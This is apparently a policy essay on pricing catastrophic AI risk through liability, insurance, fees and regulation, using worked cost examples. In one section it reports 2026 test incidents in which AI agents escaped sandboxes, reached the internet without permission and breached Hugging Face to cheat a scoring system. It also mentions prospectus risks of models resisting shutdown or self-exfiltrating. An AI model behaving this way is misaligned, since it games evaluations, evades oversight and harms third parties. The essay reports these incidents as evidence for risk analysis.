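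To set the fee, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers, about the probability of various disasters. It would reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put a risk at 4% but the group expected only 20% to do so, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so an expert will usually expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. Trout would exclude a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, so that it could not lower the fee by understating the danger.

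The method rewards honesty, but if most of the experts were too optimistic, they could all answer honestly and the fee would still be too low. Trout criticizes the old federal charge for nuclear indemnity, which depended only on a reactor's maximum power and so gave its owner no reason to run it more safely. He recommends tying the AI fee to the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Unless the survey also took account of each developer's precautions, that fee would likewise give developers no reason to be safer. Trout would use the money to support safety research, with the government adding more to projects that attracted many contributors.

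*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining public and private cover. Developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. How careful insurers and developers were under this scheme would depend heavily on what the government charged. Trout notes that the federal terrorism insurance programme does not base its charges on risk, and cites evidence that the programme has made insurers less careful. If the government covered all losses above $20 billion for free, developers would have no reason to worry about those losses.

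*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes asking insurers for estimates of AI risk without requiring them to sell cover. The exercise would be similar to one the US Treasury runs every year for terrorism, in which it describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane explodes over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers with significant business in the field have to answer, and more than 700 appear to have taken part in 2017. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

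Such an exercise would help with the problem Trout identifies, because it would make insurers think about disasters that had not occurred to them. It could also help the state decide how much cover to require. But the Treasury tells insurers to assume that the attack happens, so their answers estimate the size of the harm, H, but not its probability, p(x). A developer with θ = 1/4 could accept the $100 billion figure without changing its mind about the risk. Insurers also lose nothing if their answers are wrong, so they have less financial reason to be accurate than when they set a premium.

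### What developers can buy in late 2026

Ordinary AI mistakes are already insurable. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. Weil reports that by July 2026, underwriters at Lloyd's of London were backing policies against chatbot errors, and some cyber insurers had extended their cover to security failures caused by AI. Developers' general policies may also pay when an AI agent gives bad advice or writes faulty code, although few mention AI explicitly.

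Some insurers are withdrawing from these risks as losses grow. Trout cites a late-2025 announcement that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, would offer exclusions for generative AI. Specialist start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo are trying to provide the missing coverage. A standalone AI policy could give a clearer outside estimate of the risk than a general policy, because the insurer would have to price the AI risk separately.

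Catastrophes remain almost entirely uninsured. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also cap the payout for any one incident, often far below their total limit. Weil doubts that the market will offer catastrophe cover on its own, because developers have little reason to pay for insurance against damages they could never afford. The FRONTIER Act would need an amendment to create demand for such cover.

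Catastrophe cover would probably cost much more than cyber insurance, which currently costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit each year in typical cases. In the running example, accurately priced catastrophe cover costs 2% of the limit with the best care and 4% with the care that the optimistic developer takes. Trout expects that insurers who agreed to cover frontier AI catastrophes at all might charge more than 10%, which would be over $200 million a year on a $2 billion policy.

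## Who is wrong, the developer or the outsider

Replacing the developer's estimate with an outsider's helps only if the outsider's is closer to the truth. The running example, in which a developer puts the yearly risk at 1% and an outsider puts it at 4%, has so far assumed that the outsider's estimate is correct, but the outsider may be wrong. A government therefore needs evidence about which side is more likely to be wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

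### Tests that reached real systems

The best evidence that developers underestimate risk comes from accidents during testing in 2026. The largest was the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws and ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the sandbox. But the models got out by combining previously unknown flaws in a service that let them install software.

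OpenAI relied on the sandbox so heavily that it left out other precautions. It already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run this software on these tests. It later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The version available at the time might have done worse, because OpenAI may have since improved the software using what it learned from the incident. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* criticizes OpenAI for treating the sandbox as reliable while pushing models to defeat obstacles.

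OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Stack cites a Financial Times report that someone had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signs.

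Three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that, apart from what they note in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents developed a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. This supports OpenAI's explanation that the agents broke in to cheat. A commenter on the report's LessWrong page objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that US transport-accident investigators have.

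According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, which suggests that the company wrongly thought the tests were isolated.

These accidents mostly reveal mistakes about how well precautions work, which lead a liable developer to take too little care. Suppose five developers, like the one in the near-miss example, each expect a near miss in 10% of years, while the reference estimate is 40%. The chance that at least three of them have a near miss in the same year is about 1% on the developers' estimate and 32% on the reference estimate. A developer that began 90% confident in its own estimate should be only about 20% confident after at least three near misses in one year.

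That calculation treats the incidents as independent, which they probably weren't. The companies were running similar tests, and OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted the others to look for breaches of their own. If the three incidents count as one piece of evidence, the developer's confidence should fall only to about 69%.

Other explanations are possible. OpenAI ran its models with fewer safeguards partly to measure what they could do. A developer that knew the danger but expected other people to bear the loss might also have skipped the monitoring. OpenAI's account doesn't give any probability it assigned to a breakout beforehand, so nobody can calculate its belief ratio. And even if breakouts are more common than developers thought, these incidents don't show how often a breakout would cause a $100 billion loss.

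### Grave warnings from developers

Developers also publish warnings that sound pessimistic. In September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that AI would go "really, really badly", meaning outcomes such as existential threats or the destabilisation of society, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that a colleague of his at Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%.

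In the prospectus for its initial public offering, filed in late October 2026, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks take up more than a quarter of the document. Among them are that models could resist being shut down and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them. By comparison, SpaceX's prospectus devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

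However, a prospectus is a poor guide to what a company believes. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. They have a legal reason to do so, because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue. The list can include dangers that the company considers very unlikely, and the company doesn't have to say how likely each one is.

Amodei's figure is a probability, but we can't infer his company's belief ratio from it either. It covers AI as a whole, has no stated period, and includes outcomes much worse than a $100 billion loss. If it meant a 25% chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years from five equally dangerous developers, each developer's yearly risk would be about 0.6%, which is lower than the 1% that the optimistic developer in the running example believes. If each developer's yearly risk were really 4%, the chance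 of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be 87%. A chief executive could therefore give an alarming figure for the industry and still underestimate the risk from his own company.

Amodei might also think that his company is safer than its rivals. Anthropic's prospectus separates harm caused by its own models from an incident at any leading developer, which could damage the whole industry's reputation. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the document suggests that Anthropic is best placed to deal with the danger. When Anthropic assessed the risk from its Claude Opus 4.6 model, it examined specific pathways, such as the model sabotaging safety research or escaping with a copy of itself. Amodei answered a broader question, so his answer and that assessment could differ widely without contradicting each other.

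Some developers may be right to think they are safer than average, but they can't all be right. If each of the five put its own yearly risk at 1% and its rivals' average at 4%, at least some would be wrong. A regulator could detect this without knowing the true risk by asking every developer for both figures. It couldn't tell, though, whether the developers were underestimating their own risk or overestimating their rivals'.

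A developer may also believe that its release reduces the total risk. If customers would otherwise use a rival's system with a 4% yearly risk, replacing it with one that has a 3% risk makes the world safer. But if the rival keeps operating at the same scale, the new system adds to the risk. An optimistic developer can also be wrong about what would happen without its release.

An opinion article in Common Dreams cites the 25% figure and the prospectus as grounds for requiring AI developers to get a federal licence before they can sell shares. It notes that the disclosures warn investors but do nothing for the public. That is a good reason to want outside scrutiny, but neither source gives a regulator a number for setting a tax or a standard of care.

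### Outsiders make mistakes too

Outsiders who are independent of the developer can still misjudge risk. One of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the findings had surprised her. If someone who studies AI risk professionally didn't expect this behaviour, an ordinary regulator or insurer probably wouldn't have either.

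The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters, found in 2026 that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. Outsiders also disagree about the danger. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events, gave a median of 0.38%.

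The surprise about the attack and the error about progress both came from expecting too little of AI. They therefore support the worry that outsiders share developers' optimism more than the worry that outsiders exaggerate the risk. But more progress doesn't necessarily mean more harm, since better models could also improve safeguards. Insurers that exclude AI from their policies may be reacting to uncertainty rather than to a high estimate of the risk.

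### Whose beliefs should count

Even if the evidence can't settle who is right, a government needs a way to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. Guerreiro and colleagues judge it by the planner's beliefs alone. Under those beliefs, the $3 billion release in the running example loses society $2 billion a year, however confident the developer is that the system is safe. But this method takes the planner's estimate as given, so it can't show who is right.

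Franzoni gives weight to both sides' beliefs, as long as they are compatible with the evidence. That condition rules out few beliefs about a catastrophe that has never happened, since even ten years without one are compatible with a yearly risk of either 1% or 4%. Near misses can narrow the range of compatible beliefs, and after the incidents of 2026 it would be harder to defend a belief that sandboxes almost never fail.

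Taking both beliefs seriously creates another problem, since two people may agree to something only because each expects the other to lose. Suppose two people disagree about a $100,000 debt, each is 80% sure of winning in court, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. The plaintiff expects to gain $70,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose only $30,000, so they can't agree on a settlement. If they agreed on the plaintiff's chances, whatever they were, both would do better to settle for the expected award and save the legal costs.

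Franzoni therefore tests his results against No Betting Pareto Dominance, a criterion from Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014). A change passes if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off according to each side's own beliefs, and if the same would hold under some single belief shared by everyone. Going to trial fails because no shared belief would justify it.

In the running example, a release can pass this criterion and still fail by the planner's yardstick. Suppose the developer with θ = 1/4 can pay the victims $100 billion, and that this would fully compensate them. The developer expects to gain $1 billion a year from the $3 billion system, and the victims expect to lose nothing. This would still be true if everyone shared the developer's belief, so the release passes. If the developer is wrong, its shareholders bear the loss.

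The result changes if the developer has only $25 billion, because the victims would then bear the other $75 billion of a catastrophe. Even if the two sides agreed on the level of care that suited them best, they would expect a combined cost of $3.6 billion a year, with the developer using its own estimate of the risk and the victims using the reference estimate. The system is worth only $3 billion, so no payment between them could make both sides accept its release. The criterion also doesn't support a release that could kill people whom money can't compensate.

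The test is weaker when damages exceed the harm. If a court raised damages from $100 billion to $400 billion, the developer would spend another $1 billion on care. The change could meet Franzoni's condition even if the extra care cost $98 billion. Spending that much would be justified only if both sides believed a catastrophe was certain without it, and neither side believes that.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), whom Franzoni cites, proposed accepting a verdict only if it holds under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. If the risk estimates range from the developer's to the reference estimate, and the developer takes the level of care that is best under each one, a system worth less than $2 billion a year should never go ahead and one worth more than $4 billion always should. Between those values, the criterion gives no answer, so the government has to decide whose estimate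 to trust.

### What developers know

Developers have a good claim to that trust because they know their systems best. They hold the training records and unpublished test results, and their staff can notice a change in a model months before an outsider does. Strict liability lets them use this knowledge without explaining it to anyone.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability is more attractive when injurers know more about the risk than regulators do, and it often costs less to administer because courts act only after harm. Regulation is more attractive when injurers can't pay for the harm or are unlikely to be sued. Shavell adds that regulators can sometimes know more, especially when understanding a risk takes expensive research that a private company has too little reason to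 fund.

A variation on the running example can measure the value of the developer's knowledge. Suppose expected harm is $1 billion divided by x for a safer developer and $9 billion divided by x for a riskier one. Each developer knows its own type, but the regulator knows only the average and must set the same standard of care for both.

| Policy | θ = 1 | θ = 1/2 | θ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | 4.00 | 4.24 | 5.00 |
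| One standard for both, without liability | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Strict liability plus the best minimum standard | 4.00 | 4.18 | 4.47 |

(Figures are the average total cost to society per developer, in billions of dollars a year.)

Strict liability alone does better than the uniform standard as long as θ is above 0.38, which means that developers underestimate the risk by a factor of less than about 2.6. If they underestimate it by more than that, the social loss from their optimism exceeds the benefit of their knowledge.

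Combining liability with a minimum standard can do better than either alone. With θ = 1/2, the best minimum is $1 billion, less than half the $2.24 billion the regulator would require without liability. The minimum makes the safer developer spend more, while liability leads the riskier one to spend $2.1 billion. Shavell reached the same general conclusion in a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), where liability is too weak because injurers may lack the money to pay or may never face a lawsuit. Underestimating the risk weakens liability in the same way.

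*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) makes a related case for combining regulation with negligence. An injurer that can't predict what standard a court will apply may take too little care, and a safety rule can correct this. The paper also finds that the rule should be less strict when combined with liability than when used alone. The argument applies well to AI because courts have not yet settled what counts as reasonable care by a leading developer.

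Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators and the two disagree only slightly. They see America's reliance on lawsuits as consistent with the assumption that both conditions hold.

But having the information doesn't guarantee a good estimate. At OpenAI, the managers who handled the security incident in early July didn't know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realize that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face, which had poorer records than OpenAI, had recognized that it was under attack and contacted the FBI.

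Developers also have financial reasons to interpret doubtful evidence favourably. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, and can't cancel about 80% of it. A long pause would be very expensive for a company with such commitments. But a developer can share its records with an outsider who has no stake in the answer, so a government can use the developer's knowledge without accepting its estimate of the risk.

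### What each mistake costs

Suppose again that the reference estimate is correct, but an outsider who sets the required care and decides on releases estimates the risk at four times its true level. This outsider minimizes x + 16/x and requires $4 billion of care. The table compares the result with the one for a developer that underestimates the risk fourfold.

| | Developer underestimates fourfold | Outsider overestimates fourfold |
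|---|---|---|
| Care ($bn a year) | 1 | 4 |
| Actual chance of catastrophe | 4% | 1% |
| Actual total cost ($bn a year) | 5 | 5 |
| Allows systems worth more than ($bn a year) | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong release decisions | Launches systems worth $2–4bn | Blocks systems worth $4–8bn |

The two mistakes about care each cost society a net $1 billion. The developer saves $1 billion on precautions but causes another $2 billion of expected harm, while the outsider prevents $1 billion of expected harm at an extra cost of $2 billion. A different formula for p(x) could make either mistake the more expensive one.

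The mistakes about release affect different systems. Blocking a system worth $6 billion a year, as the outsider would, costs society a net $2 billion a year. Launching one worth $3 billion, as the developer would, costs the same. If potential systems were spread evenly in value from zero to $8 billion or more, the two mistakes would again cost equal amounts, an average of $1 billion a year for each potential system. The outsider's mistake would be worse if most systems were worth between $4 billion and $8 billion, and the developer's if most were worth between $2 billion and $4 billion.

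The two errors also harm different people. If the outsider is too cautious, the developer loses profit and customers go without a useful product, whereas strangers may lose their property or their lives if the developer is too optimistic.

### When harm can't be undone

A regulator can lift a mistaken ban after a year, but it may be unable to reverse a mistaken release. Suppose a system is worth $5 billion a year for ten years and is equally likely to have the risk of the safer or the riskier developer described above. Everyone will learn which kind it is within a year, whether or not the developer releases it. Releasing it now would bring an expected net gain of about $0.5 billion in the first year. After that, society would gain $3 billion a year from the system if it were the safer kind and lose $1 billion a year if it were the riskier kind, even with the best care.

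| | Release now | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can withdraw the system | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| Nobody can withdraw the system | 9.5 | 13.5 |

(Figures are society's expected net gain over ten years, in billions of dollars.)

If the developer can withdraw the system, an early release is slightly better. If it can't, perhaps because it has published the model's weights, waiting is better by $4 billion, even though an immediate release would also have a positive expected value. An outsider's excessive caution would therefore do less damage when the system can't be withdrawn, provided that the outsider revised its position once the evidence arrived.

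Waiting is worthwhile only if it brings knowledge. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast a model by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in which people learn about the danger as time passes, with one by Gans (2024), in which they learn by using the technology. The first model favours delay, while the second can favour faster adoption if people can reverse it. A banned system builds up no safety record, so an outsider who overestimates its danger may never discover the mistake unless someone can test the system safely before release.

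Delay can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies before a useful medical system becomes available. If the possible harm is human extinction, however, nobody would be left to compensate or to learn from the mistake, and the $100 billion figure would no longer apply. This justifies accepting much more caution that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't justify banning every system that someone can connect to extinction, because some of those systems might reduce other grave risks.

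OpenAI made its procedures more cautious after the Hugging Face attack. When its monitoring software raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the earlier procedure, the staff who received the June 27 alert let the test continue. The new rule will probably interrupt some harmless tests, but OpenAI can restart those.
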